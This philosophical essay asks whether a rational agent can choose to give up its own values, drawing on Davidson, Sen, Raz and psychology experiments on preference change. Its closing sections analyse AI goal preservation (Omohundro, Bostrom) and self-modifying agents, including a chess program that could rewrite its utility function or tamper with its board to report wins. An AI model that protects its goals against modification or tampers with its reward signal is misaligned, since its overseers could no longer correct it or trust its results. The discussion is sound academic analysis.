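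Weakness of will is a less dramatic and more common example. Donald Davidson's 1970 paper on the subject describes a man who remembers in bed that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He judges that it would be better, all things considered, to stay where he is, since his teeth will survive one night and getting up will spoil his sleep. He gets up and brushes them anyway. In Davidson's view, the man acts for a reason even though he thinks he has a better reason not to.

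If premise 1 means only that one of the agent's values helped produce the choice, weakness of will does not threaten it, because Davidson's man cares about his teeth, just as the man with the film enjoys films. But if it means that the choice follows the agent's overall verdict, Davidson's man is a counterexample. The weaker reading is not enough for the original argument, because on that reading Ingrid's decision might express only a minor value.

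It can also be hard to tell weakness from a change of mind. At midnight the man with the film may sincerely say that watching it is the best use of his evening. Watson notes that a desire can colour a person's judgement, so that he approves of its object only while he wants it. Watson concedes that such judgements make it harder to identify someone's values, though his appeal to cool moments is meant to exclude them.

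### Picking

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser discuss how agents select between options they have no reason to rank. A shopper who wants a tin of soup and sees identical tins takes one of them. Her values explain why she took soup, but not why she took that particular tin.

We can say that the shopper chose to take a tin and that which tin they took was like a coin toss. No plausible version of premise 1 requires an explanation of why they took that one. Picking matters more when the options are important. If Ingrid had no reason to prefer either another decade of campaigning or a decade without it, she might just pick one. If she picked the decade without it, giving up the river would be consistent with her values but not supported by them.

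### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they get close to the free states, Huck's conscience troubles him. He has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is stealing, and Jim's owner has never harmed Huck. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim, but when two armed men looking for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck says white. He tricks them into keeping away, and then despises himself for being too weak to do what he believes is right.

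Jonathan Bennett's essay *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) treats Huck's decision not to turn Jim in as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Huck can give arguments for turning Jim in, but has only his feelings against it. If Huck's values are the principles he would state in a cool moment, as on Watson's account, then his best act in the book goes against them. It would be a deliberate choice that doesn't express what he values, and we would admire him for it.

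Nomy Arpaly rejects this description in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). She argues that Huck has spent weeks seeing that Jim hopes, worries and grieves much as he does, and that Huck responds to what makes Jim worth helping, although he couldn't state it as a reason. On her view, Huck tells the lie out of concern for what is in fact morally important, and he deserves credit for it.

If Arpaly is right, this case is not a counterexample to premise 1, because Huck's choice expresses something he cares about. But Huck sincerely disowns his concern for Jim and wishes he were the sort of boy who could report him, so this defence implies that we can't learn what he values from his considered judgements or his second-order desires. It also implies that people can be wrong about their own values, and that disowning a value doesn't get rid of it. Ingrid might announce that the river no longer matters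 to her, believe it, and still take the early train to a hearing.

### Sen on commitment

Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) distinguishes two kinds of concern for other people, sympathy and commitment. If hearing about torture makes you sick and you act partly for that reason, you are acting from sympathy. If it wouldn't make you feel any worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, that is commitment. Someone who acts from commitment may knowingly choose an option that is worse for her than another available to her. Sen thought this separated choice from personal welfare, which economists had linked by using the word "preference" for both.

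Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that this is unfair. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and when the first says the small one, the second points out that this is the one he got. Sen observes that the first boy would have no complaint if he would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, because he would be happy to see his friend with the large one. His anger suggests that he would have taken the small one out of politeness, even though this would have left him worse off.

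Hausman replies that the boy isn't choosing against his preferences. On Hausman's broad definition of preference, manners are part of how the boy ranks his options, and overall he prefers to take the small apple. This seems right about the apples, and it also means that ordinary cases of commitment don't threaten premise 1. Someone who campaigns against torture even though it leaves her worse off, for example, is clearly expressing her values.

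Sen later described a more radical kind of commitment, in which a person acts on goals that are not her own. Philip Pettit (2005) accepts that commitment can change an agent's goals, but he doubts that it can displace them altogether. If Ingrid spends a weekend delivering leaflets for a neighbour's campaign that she thinks pointless, Pettit would say that helping her neighbour has become one of her goals. Her weekend is hard to describe in any other way. But if we must describe every case this way, the claim that people act on their own goals is true by definition, like the egoist's claim.

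### The fully rational agent

Premise 1 is about rational agents, so its defender can say that addicts and weak-willed film-watchers don't count. Watson comes close to describing the agent the premise requires. He thinks God, as traditionally conceived, is the only agent who is free without qualification, because judgement is God's only source of motivation. Human beings are "only more or less free agents, typically less".

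If "rational" means "always acts on its values", premise 1 is true by stipulation. It can still be useful, just as physicists can learn a lot by studying surfaces without friction. But we can then apply the argument to Ingrid only if we already know that her decision came from her values, and we can't learn that from the premise. If she left the committee out of exhaustion, against her own judgement, she was not rational in the stipulated sense and the argument doesn't cover her. The stipulation also doesn't rule out giving up a value, since it requires each choice to match only the values the agent has at the time.

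One could also treat the match as a norm, so that rationality requires people to do what they judge best and a mismatch is possible but is a failing. Arpaly doubts this. In a 2000 paper, she describes Emily, who believes she should finish a doctorate in chemistry but has become restless, sad and poorly motivated. The programme doesn't suit her, and her feelings respond to that fact before her judgement does. One day she drops out, thinking that she is being foolish. Arpaly argues that Emily may be acting more rationally than if she had followed her own judgement, because she is responding to good reasons that she has failed to take into account. Similarly, Ingrid could be right to walk away from the river even if she believed that she ought to stay.

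### Experiments on choice and preference

In the cases so far, people are assumed to have their values before they choose. Psychologists have tested whether choosing can change what people like. If it can, a choice may come before the preference it seems to express, much as Sartre said of his student.

In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), Brehm reported an experiment with 225 female students at the University of Minnesota. Each rated eight articles, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. As payment, she could choose one of two of these articles to take home. The experimenter boxed her choice and put it with her belongings, and she then rated all eight again. Brehm expected the choice to cause dissonance, a discomfort at having rejected something with good points, which people reduce by thinking better of what they took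 and worse of what they left.

When the two articles had started with similar ratings, the chosen one rose by an average of 0.26 points and the rejected one fell by 0.66, after a correction for random drift, so the gap between them widened by 0.92 points. When the first ratings were further apart and the choice was easier, the gap widened by 0.62 points, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. Among students who also read a report on the good and bad points of the two articles, the gap widened by 0.79 points after a close choice and 0.11 after an easy one, and this difference was significant. Students who received an article as a gift, without choosing, did not come to like it more.

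Brehm left out 48 students who had chosen the article they first rated lower. Psychologists used versions of his design, called the free-choice paradigm, for half a century, and many made similar exclusions or sorted people by what they chose. Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that this method can produce the effect even if nobody's preferences change.

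Their argument depends on ratings being imperfect measures of liking, and on choices revealing a little more about it. Suppose that a group of people all rank print X two places above print Y, and that when they rank the prints again later, X is still two places ahead on average. Now divide them according to which print they would choose. The numbers here are invented:

- 75% choose X. They really do like it better, and in the second ranking it is 3 places ahead on average.
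- 25% choose Y. Their first ranking was misleading, and in the second ranking X is 1 place behind on average.

The average for the whole group is unchanged at 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−1) = 2. But the chosen print has gained 1 place on the rejected one in the first group and 3 places in the second. Averaged over everybody, the apparent shift towards the chosen print is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 places. Leaving out the people who chose Y, as Brehm did, still gives an apparent shift of 1 place.

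To test this, Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank fifteen art prints twice and to choose between the ones they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose between the two rankings, and half chose after both. The chosen print gained 2.20 places on the rejected one among students who chose between the rankings and 1.75 among those who chose after both, but the difference was not significant. In a second study, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose. The gains were 1.94 and 0.94 places, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

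Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's theorem is incorrect as stated, though they recovered a version of it. The worry that the paradigm can appear to show preference change when preferences are fixed doesn't depend on the general theorem. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people with fixed preferences and noisy ratings, and the gap between the ratings of chosen and rejected options still widened after the choice.

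Later experimenters have removed the artefact in several ways. Izuma and Murayama describe a study by Tali Sharot and colleagues in which people believed they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed on a screen too briefly to read. The screen showed only nonsense strings, so the choices could not reveal any existing preference. People's ratings of the destinations they thought they had chosen still rose, but not when a computer chose for them. Izuma and Murayama found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations across four studies with suitable controls, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of the literature. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) reports an effect of 0.40 across 43 studies with 2,191 participants, and no sign that unpublished studies that failed to find the effect explained the result.

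The effect doesn't appear everywhere. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) paid people according to their choices between lotteries. Each participant first saw eight target lotteries, each paired with an alternative. The alternatives were plainly better than the targets for a randomly selected half of the participants and plainly worse for the rest, which controlled what people chose without deceiving them. Participants then chose between each target and a new lottery. Among the 586 who had always taken the plainly better option, those who had chosen the targets picked them again 6.05 times out of eight on average, and those who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times. But nobody has to justify an obvious choice, so this result doesn't count strongly against Brehm's idea that difficult choices change what people like.

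### Choice blindness

In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Most of the time people did not notice the switch, and they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers named this choice blindness.

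*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the swap affected later choices. Forty participants, mostly students, saw fifteen pairs, and the experimenter swapped the faces in three of them. Participants detected 11% of the swaps immediately and about a third in total, counting cases where they said afterwards that something had seemed odd. When they saw the pairs again, they chose the same face as before 93% of the time if there had been no swap and 57% of the time if there had. For swaps they had not detected, the figure was 44%, so they chose the face they had originally rejected more often than not. They also rated the rejected faces higher when they saw the faces one at a time at the end.

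The experimenter made the swap, so the participants' original preferences can't explain why their preferences shifted towards the face they had rejected. But believing they had chosen it may not have been enough to cause the shift. They had also held the photograph and thought of things to say in its favour, and that alone might make someone like a face more.

### From toasters to values

Brehm told his students that "desirability" meant an article's net usefulness, including how much they needed it. A student who raised her rating of the toaster may have changed her view of how useful it would be, while valuing breakfast as much as before. Her preference between two appliances changed, but such preferences depend on beliefs, so her final values may not have changed. The ratings of faces and paintings are closer to liking something for its own sake. Still, little was at stake in the experiments,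 and they mostly concern options that people found nearly equal, which is not how Ingrid saw a free river and a dam.

Johansson and colleagues report that they and others have also found choice blindness in moral judgements about current political issues, and that it influenced voting intentions in the week before a national election. If people can be led to argue for the opposite of their stated moral view, some of those views are less fixed than they sound. But someone who defends a questionnaire answer may not have cared much about the issue, and forty years of campaigning is better evidence of caring than such an answer.

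The experiments do weaken one kind of evidence about Ingrid. Suppose that a year after moving she says she always wanted a quiet life. Someone who believes that rational choices always express existing values will take this as confirmation, but we would also expect her to say it if she had chosen the quiet life for some other reason, or almost at random, and had come to like it because she chose it.

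## Acting against a value, revising it and ceasing to hold it

A friend who says that Ingrid has given up the river could mean several things, and in some of those cases Ingrid still values it as much as ever.

| What happens | Example | Does she still value the river? |
|---|---|---|
| She trades it off against another value | She misses a hearing to go to her daughter's wedding | Yes |
| She acts against it | She thinks she ought to go to the hearing, but stays in bed | Yes |
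| Her plans change because her beliefs did | She stops opposing a weir when an ecologist persuades her that it will help the fish | Yes |
| She revises it for reasons | She comes to think that a free river matters less than she had supposed | Less than before, or not at all |
| She loses it unawares | Her interest fades over ten years and she doesn't notice | No |
| She abandons it on purpose | She moves away so that she will stop caring | Not once the plan has worked |
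| She defers to someone else | She lets the committee's lawyer decide what she should do about the dam | Usually |

It is easy to mistake a trade-off for a loss. Suppose that Ingrid cares only about the river and her family, and that she scores her options like this:

score = w × R + (1 − w) × F

R is the good an option does for the river, F is the good it does for her family, w is the weight she gives the river, and 1 − w is the weight she gives her family. A hearing has R = 5 and F = 0. The wedding has R = 0 and F = 10, and an ordinary Sunday lunch has R = 0 and F = 4. If w is 0.6, the hearing scores 3, the wedding 4 and the lunch 1.6, so she will miss a hearing for the wedding but not for lunch. If w falls to 0.4, the hearing scores 2 and the lunch 2.4, so she will start to miss hearings for lunch. She still values the river, and would go to a hearing if she had nothing else to do that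 day. She stops valuing it only when w reaches 0. She acts against the value if w is still 0.6 but she skips a hearing for lunch.

Changing a plan is harder to distinguish from revising a value. If the ecologist turned out to be wrong about the weir, Ingrid would oppose it again, so she cared about the river all along. But people also revise their values because of what they learn. Someone who loses her faith may stop valuing prayer. Perhaps she valued it only as a way of pleasing God, but we can't assume that about every believer.

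A person can lose a value without noticing and without making any choice about values. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, a study of a Dutch panel over twelve years, cites three sources of value change in adults that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz listed: events such as wars and economic crises, physical decline, and turning points such as marriage and retirement. People choose to marry and retire, though, and sometimes they can foresee how this will change their values. A climber who chooses to have a child, expecting to lose interest in climbing as a result, knowingly brings about that loss. He therefore counts as abandoning the value, although he might have kept it if he could have had both the child and his interest in climbing.

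### Adding dates to the argument

Premise 1 doesn't specify when the agent holds the values that its choice expresses. The natural reading is that it holds them when it chooses. With dates, the argument becomes:

1. A choice that a rational agent makes at time 1 expresses values it holds at time 1.
2. If the agent abandons its values, it chooses at time 1 to do so.
3. So this choice expresses values that the agent holds at time 1.
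4. So the agent still holds those values at time 2.

Line 4 doesn't follow, because a choice can express a value that the agent holds at time 1 and cause the agent to lack it at time 2. Similarly, someone must hold a post to resign from it.

A defender of the argument needs another premise to reach line 4, perhaps that a value lasts as long as the effects of the choices it produces. It is hard to see why anyone would believe this. Nor would it help to describe the agent with a single, unchanging utility function that covers its whole life. Such a function exists for any behaviour, as the example of Bernard and his tea showed, so its existence is no evidence that a value has lasted.

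The undated argument is tempting partly because abandoning a value can take a long time. Ingrid's project takes about two years, and for much of that time, anyone who asks whether she has abandoned the value will find that she still has some concern for the river.

### The concerts and the drug

To illustrate the reply, suppose that Odile cares only about the number of concerts in her town next year. She organises most of them herself. Someone offers her a drug that would make her care only about gardens.

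- If she refuses the drug, there will be 10 concerts.
- If she takes it, she will stop organising and there will be 2.

Odile refuses. Her decision illustrates goal preservation, the claim that a rational agent tends to keep its present goals because keeping them helps it achieve them.

Now a rich patron who wants the town planted with roses promises to pay for 30 more concerts if Odile takes the drug. There will then be 2 + 30 = 32 concerts, so she takes it. Her value is self-effacing here, meaning it is better served if she stops holding it. She doesn't need to trust the patron much. If he keeps his promise with probability p, taking the drug gives an expected 2 + 30p concerts, which is more than 10 whenever p is above about 0.27.

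At time 1 Odile cares only about concerts, so she makes both decisions by counting them. At time 2 she cares only about gardens, so she won't protest if the patron cancels half the programme. If someone offers her an antidote, she will want to know what it would do for the gardens.

Odile's case suits the original argument better than Ingrid's does. Ingrid's decision might have expressed her wish for a quiet old age, in which case line 3 of that argument would be false. Odile has no other value for her choice to express, so line 3 is true of her. Her choice expresses the value she gives up. But she no longer holds that value at time 2, so line 4 is false.

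### Service or abandonment?

A defender of the argument can reply that Odile didn't abandon her value, since she acted on it for as long as she held it. She took the drug for the sake of the concerts, and there are more of them as a result. Similarly, when a mother gives her baby up for adoption because another family can look after it better, it would be unfair to say that she has abandoned it.

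This is right about the concerts. Odile didn't neglect them, so she didn't abandon her value if that means neglecting the thing one values. But the mother in the comparison still loves her child. If she also took a drug that made her indifferent to the child, she would no longer love it, even if she took the drug out of love. Odile has likewise stopped holding a value by choice, and the puzzle was whether an agent can do that.

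A value can still have effects after a person has stopped holding it, just as a dead man's wishes can determine who gets his house. The defender might add that Odile's old value is the reason there are so many concerts at time 2, but this does not show that she still holds it then.

Part of the objection still holds. If Odile always chooses what she expects to produce the most concerts, she will never take the drug on terms that she expects to reduce their number. This limits when she can give up her value, but doesn't show that she can't.

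An agent can also give up a value without serving it. If the patron offers exactly 8 extra concerts, there will be 10 whether or not she takes the drug, so she can choose arbitrarily. If she takes it, she loses the value without getting any more concerts than she would have had anyway. An agent with several values can even give one up when doing so makes things worse by that value's standards. Ingrid's withdrawal is probably bad for the river, but she may accept this for the sake of her grandchildren or her sleep.

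### Following someone else's judgement

Suppose Ingrid stays on the committee but decides to do whatever its lawyer tells her about the dam. The lawyer tells her to skip a hearing she would otherwise have attended, and she skips it. We could say that obeying the lawyer is now her only value concerning the dam, or that she still has all her old values but has stopped consulting them.

Robert Paul Wolff's *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) helps to explain what it means to stop consulting one's values. Wolff thought that people have a duty to be autonomous, which means deciding for themselves what they ought to do. He imagined being on a sinking ship while the captain gives orders about the lifeboats. A passenger may do as the captain says because confusion would lead to deaths. But if she would have followed any other passenger whom people had started to obey, she isn't obeying the captain in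 Wolff's sense, because his command isn't her reason for acting. She has consulted her own values and decided on that basis to go along with him.

Wolff also thought that people can forfeit their autonomy by doing what someone tells them without asking whether it is good or wise. They can do this for a limited range of questions, as patients do when they let a doctor decide their treatment. He held that they remain responsible for what they do. Wolff was writing about judgement, not values, but people can let someone else decide how to pursue a goal and still care about it, as his patient presumably still wants to get well.

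In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". He calls his answer the service conception. Roughly, an authority is legitimate if people will better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying its directives than by relying on their own judgement, and if getting the matter right is more important than deciding for oneself. A lawyer who knows the planning rules might meet this standard for Ingrid.

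Raz also argued that an authority's directive replaces some of a person's other reasons instead of just being added to them, so that someone who accepts the directive no longer acts on her own assessment of those reasons. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) he described Jeremy, a soldier whose commanding officer orders him to take a tradesman's van. When a friend gives him strong arguments for disobeying, Jeremy admits that the arguments may be right but thinks it isn't for him to act on them. Raz called the order an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Jeremy also admits that he ought to refuse an order to commit an atrocity. So he still has his other values but has set some of them aside, within limits that those values help to determine.

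On this picture Ingrid keeps her values but stops consulting them. Some people may instead value obedience for its own sake, and they would behave the same way from day to day, but a change in circumstances could reveal the difference. If the lawyer began to take money from the dam's builders, Ingrid, who deferred to her for the river's sake, would stop listening once she found out, whereas someone who valued only obeying the lawyer would carry on. If the lawyer retired, Ingrid would look for good advice elsewhere or start making up her own mind again, whereas someone who valued obedience in general would look for another person to obey, on either side of the dispute.

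Deference also complicates premise 1. If Ingrid skips the hearing even though she thinks attending would help the river, her choice doesn't seem to fit her concern for the river unless we count her trust in the lawyer among her beliefs. But her concern helped cause the choice, because it led her to defer to the lawyer.

There are two complications. Raz is concerned with the reasons that actually apply to a person, which may not match what she values. If there were good reasons for Ingrid to accept the dam, an authority that led her to accept it could be legitimate on his account, even though it would be working against something she cares about. People can also defer about what to value. If Ingrid entered a convent and the abbess told her to stop caring about the river, she might try, and might succeed. Her choice at time 1 to obey would then express her trust in the abbess, and by time 2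 she would no longer care about the river.

### Do people foresee changes in their values?

Odile knows exactly what the drug will do to her, but real people have to guess what they will care about in the future, and there is some evidence that they underestimate how much that will change.

In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 through the website of a French television programme about happiness. Participants rated the importance of ten values, such as security and hedonism. Some also gave the ratings they would have given ten years earlier, and others the ratings they expected to give ten years later. The researchers measured the size of each change and ignored its direction. They then compared the changes that people of a given age predicted with the changes that people ten years older remembered. For example, they compared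 30-year-olds' predictions about their thirties with 40-year-olds' memories of theirs.

People predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. The difference had a standardised regression coefficient of −0.46, where 0 means no difference. It was smaller among the oldest participants, at −0.34, but still clear. Women made up 82% of the sample, but men analysed separately showed the same pattern.

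The difference could arise because people exaggerate how much they have changed in the past. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this for personality, using an American survey that had tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where 1 means no change, the agreement between the two tests was 0.52. Among their own participants, present personality had an agreement of 0.51 with remembered personality and 0.65 with predicted personality. People therefore seemed to remember past change accurately but underestimate future change. Jarrett (2013) pointed out in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that they made no such check for values.

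The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a more basic problem, which *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains with an example. Someone scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion and expects to change by 15 points, but has no idea in which direction. Her future score could be 35 or 65, so her best single guess is 50, and she appears to predict no change. If c is her present score and X her future score, the study measured |E(X) − c| for people who looked forward and the average of |X − c| for people who looked back. |E(X) − c| can never be larger than the average of |X − c| that a person expects, and it is smaller whenever she thinks she might move in either direction. A gap could therefore appear even if everyone predicted accurately. Readers of Ellenberg's blog reanalysed the data where this was possible and reported that most of the effect disappeared.

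The researchers had partly anticipated this. They asked another 1,163 people simply how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", and the predicted changes were again smaller than the reported ones. But that question wasn't specifically about values.

A better test would follow the same people over time. Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) did this in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, with 155 American students over a year and 203 graduating students over four months. Across six measures of personality, values and general knowledge, participants changed more than they had predicted, by an average of 0.72 standard deviations, and more than they later remembered, by 0.51. They mainly failed to foresee changes for the worse. Those whose ratings of their values fell overall made larger errors than those whose ratings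 rose.

These figures probably overstate the mistake. Ellenberg's point applies to them too, because participants again gave one best guess for each item. People also answer a questionnaire slightly differently the second time, even when they haven't changed. That noise adds to the measured change between two sessions, but adds less to the change someone predicts minutes after giving her present rating.

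The conclusion can depend on how researchers count, even with good data. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, analysed predictions of life satisfaction by 2,390 American adults and found that 36% had expected too little change, 38% were accurate and 26% had expected too much. But the changes averaged 0.97 points in size on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with the 0.82 people had predicted. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, interpreted the same data as evidence for the illusion.

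People also see their own values as changing over time, as Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020) found in *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, which asked 934 people in four studies to rate their past, present and future values. In one of the studies, British undergraduates expected to care more in future about helpfulness and equality, and also more about wealth and power. When people's values change, concern for helpfulness and equality usually moves in the opposite direction to concern for wealth and power, so the students seem to have expected change without expecting to give anything up.

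We can be fairly confident that adults' values change and that people are poor at predicting how. The evidence that people systematically underestimate how much their values will change is weaker than the 2013 paper suggested. The studies that asked about values also recorded only how important people said each value was. Someone whose rating of security drops from 6 to 5 gives it less weight but still values it.

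Ingrid might not need to move if her concern for the river is likely to fade anyway. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, followed 1,209 German peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years, starting when they were 28 on average. As they aged, they gave more importance to a group of values that included helping others and protecting the environment. This is weak evidence about people of sixty, and caring about the environment is not the same as caring about one river, but the study gives Ingrid no reason to expect her concern to fade if she waits.

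## Why an agent would protect its current values

Odile refused the drug when it would have meant fewer concerts, and she didn't need to be attached to her love of concerts to do so. Several researchers, thinking of machines, have argued that capable agents would reason the same way about almost any goal.

Yudkowsky illustrates the argument by imagining that someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows what the pill does, so he expects to commit murders if he swallows it. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die, not because he wants to stay true to himself. He would refuse to hand a gun to a murderer for the same reason.

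Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, applied this reasoning to AI systems in general. He defines a drive as a tendency that a system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts it. He expects almost all advanced systems to protect their utility functions from modification, although he discusses exceptional systems that would want to modify them. Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, made a broader claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because the same few things are useful for almost any purpose. His examples include survival, resources and keeping one's present goals. He also thinks that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so his argument can't depend on what the agent's goals are.

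The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. An agent works for the goals it has at the time.
2. So if its goal changes, it will probably do less for its present goal in future.
3. It judges its options by its present goal.
4. So, other things being equal, it will choose to keep that goal.

Lines 1 and 2 are hard to dispute if the agent is competent and its own efforts make a difference. (If a colleague would have organised all the concerts anyway, Odile could have taken the drug without harming the concerts.) Line 3 is less secure, because someone could design an agent that judges its options in another way.

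Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is one design that builds in line 3. It is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) quotes Schmidhuber's remark that the machine can rewrite its utility function only after proving that the rewrite is "useful according to the present utility function".

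### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned the argument into theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, the agent acts at each time step and the environment returns a percept, such as an image or a line of text. A utility function gives each history of actions and percepts a number between 0 and 1. The agent adds up these numbers over all future steps, multiplying each by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1, once for every step it has to wait.

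Each action consists of something the agent does in the world and a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. It can choose any function, including the one it already has. The model therefore assumes that an agent can give up its values, and the question is when it would choose to.

Let hₖ be the history up to and including step k, and uₖ the utility function that the agent has at step k. Everitt and colleagues compare agents that score their plans in different ways at step 1:

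- **Hedonistic:** E[Σ γᵏ⁻¹ × uₖ₊₁(hₖ)]
- **Ignorant:** E[Σ γᵏ⁻¹ × u₁(hₖ)], where the agent forecasts the future as if changing its utility function would not affect what it does later
- **Realistic:** E[Σ γᵏ⁻¹ × u₁(hₖ)], where the forecast includes that effect

The sums include every step from step 1 onwards. The hedonistic agent scores each step using the function it has just chosen. The ignorant and realistic agents score every step using their current function, and differ only in their forecasts.

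Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. It can type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each step is one game, with a win worth 1 and any other result worth 0. The program wins 60% of its games with its original utility function and 10% with the new one, which gives it no reason to prefer good moves. Let γ be 0.9, so that an expected x per game is worth x + 0.9x + 0.81x + … = 10x in total. Suppose also that the edit doesn't affect the game in progress.

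If the program leaves its function alone, all three ways of scoring give 0.6 × 10 = 6. They disagree about the edit:

| Agent | Keep the function | Edit it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Edits |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 10) = 1.5 | Keeps |

The hedonistic program predicts a perfect score in every game after the edit, because its new function always gives one. The ignorant program predicts that it would still win 60% of its games after the edit. If it makes the edit, its real total by its old function will be 1.5, not the 6 it predicted.

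The theorems generalise these results. A hedonistic agent can always reach the highest possible score, 1/(1 − γ), by switching to a utility function that returns 1 for everything. This holds even if the agent correctly predicts its later behaviour. An ignorant agent gives the same score to every modification it could make, so it might damage itself by accident.

A realistic agent might still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but each later version will act as well by the original utility function as the original agent would have. If a successor would act worse by that function after some possible percept, choosing it would give the agent a lower expected score than staying as it is, because the agent gives every percept some probability. An agent that maximises its expected score would therefore not choose that successor.

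Hibbard had proved a similar proposition. In his model, a policy determines both the agent's next action and the policy it will use afterwards. He assumes that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. It follows that the agent never changes its policy. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's proposition holds for ignorant agents too. In the chess example, the strict-improvement assumption would make an ignorant program leave its function alone, because 6 is not greater than 6. Their own theorem about realistic agents doesn't need this assumption.

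Hibbard's agent can still change its mind about the facts. Hibbard explains that an agent can't assess a better way of predicting by looking ahead, because it would have to rely on its existing predictions. It learns to predict better from what has already happened, and his model already includes this kind of learning. But he thinks it is appropriate for the agent to assess a change to its utility function by looking ahead.

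Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its original utility function. A realistic agent maximises that function and makes accurate forecasts, so they accept that its good performance is nearly tautological. Their results about hedonistic and ignorant agents are more informative. Omohundro expected systems to protect their goals unless someone counteracts the tendency, but Everitt and colleagues think that designers who don't consider self-modification are likely to build hedonistic or ignorant agents, which don't reliably protect their goals.

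An agent can also protect its utility function and still not do what its designer hoped. The chess program's function counts the reward signal it receives. A realistic version would refuse to edit the function, but it might tamper with the chessboard software to make it report a win every time. Hibbard tries to prevent this by defining utility in terms of the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. For example, he cares about his dogs and believes they are resting in the kitchen, although he can't see or hear them. Since he wants them to be well, he has a reason to avoid anything that would give him a false picture of how they are.

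### Today's values and tomorrow's

The hedonistic and realistic agents use different scoring rules. If we leave out the discounting, write sₜ for the state of the world at time t and Vₜ for the agent's values at that time, and call the moment of choice t₀, then the rules are:

- **Scoring by today's values:** E[Σ Vₜ₀(sₜ)]
- **Scoring by the values held at the time:** E[Σ Vₜ(sₜ)]

To simplify Ingrid's decision, suppose she now cares only about the river, and that two years after moving she will care only about quiet. If she stays, her values won't change and the river will run free for eight of the next ten years. If she moves, it will run free for only the first five, but she will have quiet for all ten. Each year counts for 1 if it contains what the relevant values favour and 0 if it doesn't.

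- Scored by today's values, staying gets 8 and moving gets 5.
- Scored by the values held at the time, staying gets 8 and moving gets 2 + 8 = 10.

Under both rules, Ingrid should choose the option with the highest expected total. So an agent protects its values because it scores the future by the values it has now, not just because it maximises. The principle that rational agents maximise expected utility doesn't by itself require an agent to score the future that way.

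A defender of goal preservation could cite the forum reply that an agent's utility function is by definition whatever the agent is really after. On this view, an agent that scores the future by its later values has a present utility function that favours being satisfied, no matter what satisfies it. We can describe the agent that way, and it does protect something, since the hedonistic chess program has a reason after its edit to stop anyone from restoring the old function. But it didn't protect its interest in chess. The reply makes line 3 true of every agent, but only by allowing an agent's present function to favour a change in its other goals. Everitt and colleagues exclude such functions by assuming that utility depends on what happens in the world and not on which modifications the agent has made.

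There is a better reason to think that agents will usually score outcomes by their current values. If Ingrid wants the river to run free, she doesn't get what she wants by ceasing to want it. Butler and Feinberg made a similar point against the psychological egoist, who confuses what a person wants with the satisfaction of getting it. Someone who scores outcomes by whatever values they will hold at the time is treating satisfaction as the goal.

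Scoring by later values also requires comparing numbers from different utility functions, which the usual theory gives no way to do. A utility function's unit is arbitrary, so we could give each quiet year 0.5 instead of 1 without changing any of Ingrid's later preferences. Moving would then get 2 + 4 = 6, and she should stay. Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping all utilities between 0 and 1, but that is a convention for writing the functions down. People do seem to make rough comparisons of this kind, as when we advise an unhappy friend to want less, so the rule isn't absurd.

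### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the agent can foresee the effect of the change. Gandhi might well take the pill if he thought it was vitamin C. People are poor at predicting how their values will change, so the argument probably applies less to them than to a program that can read its own code.

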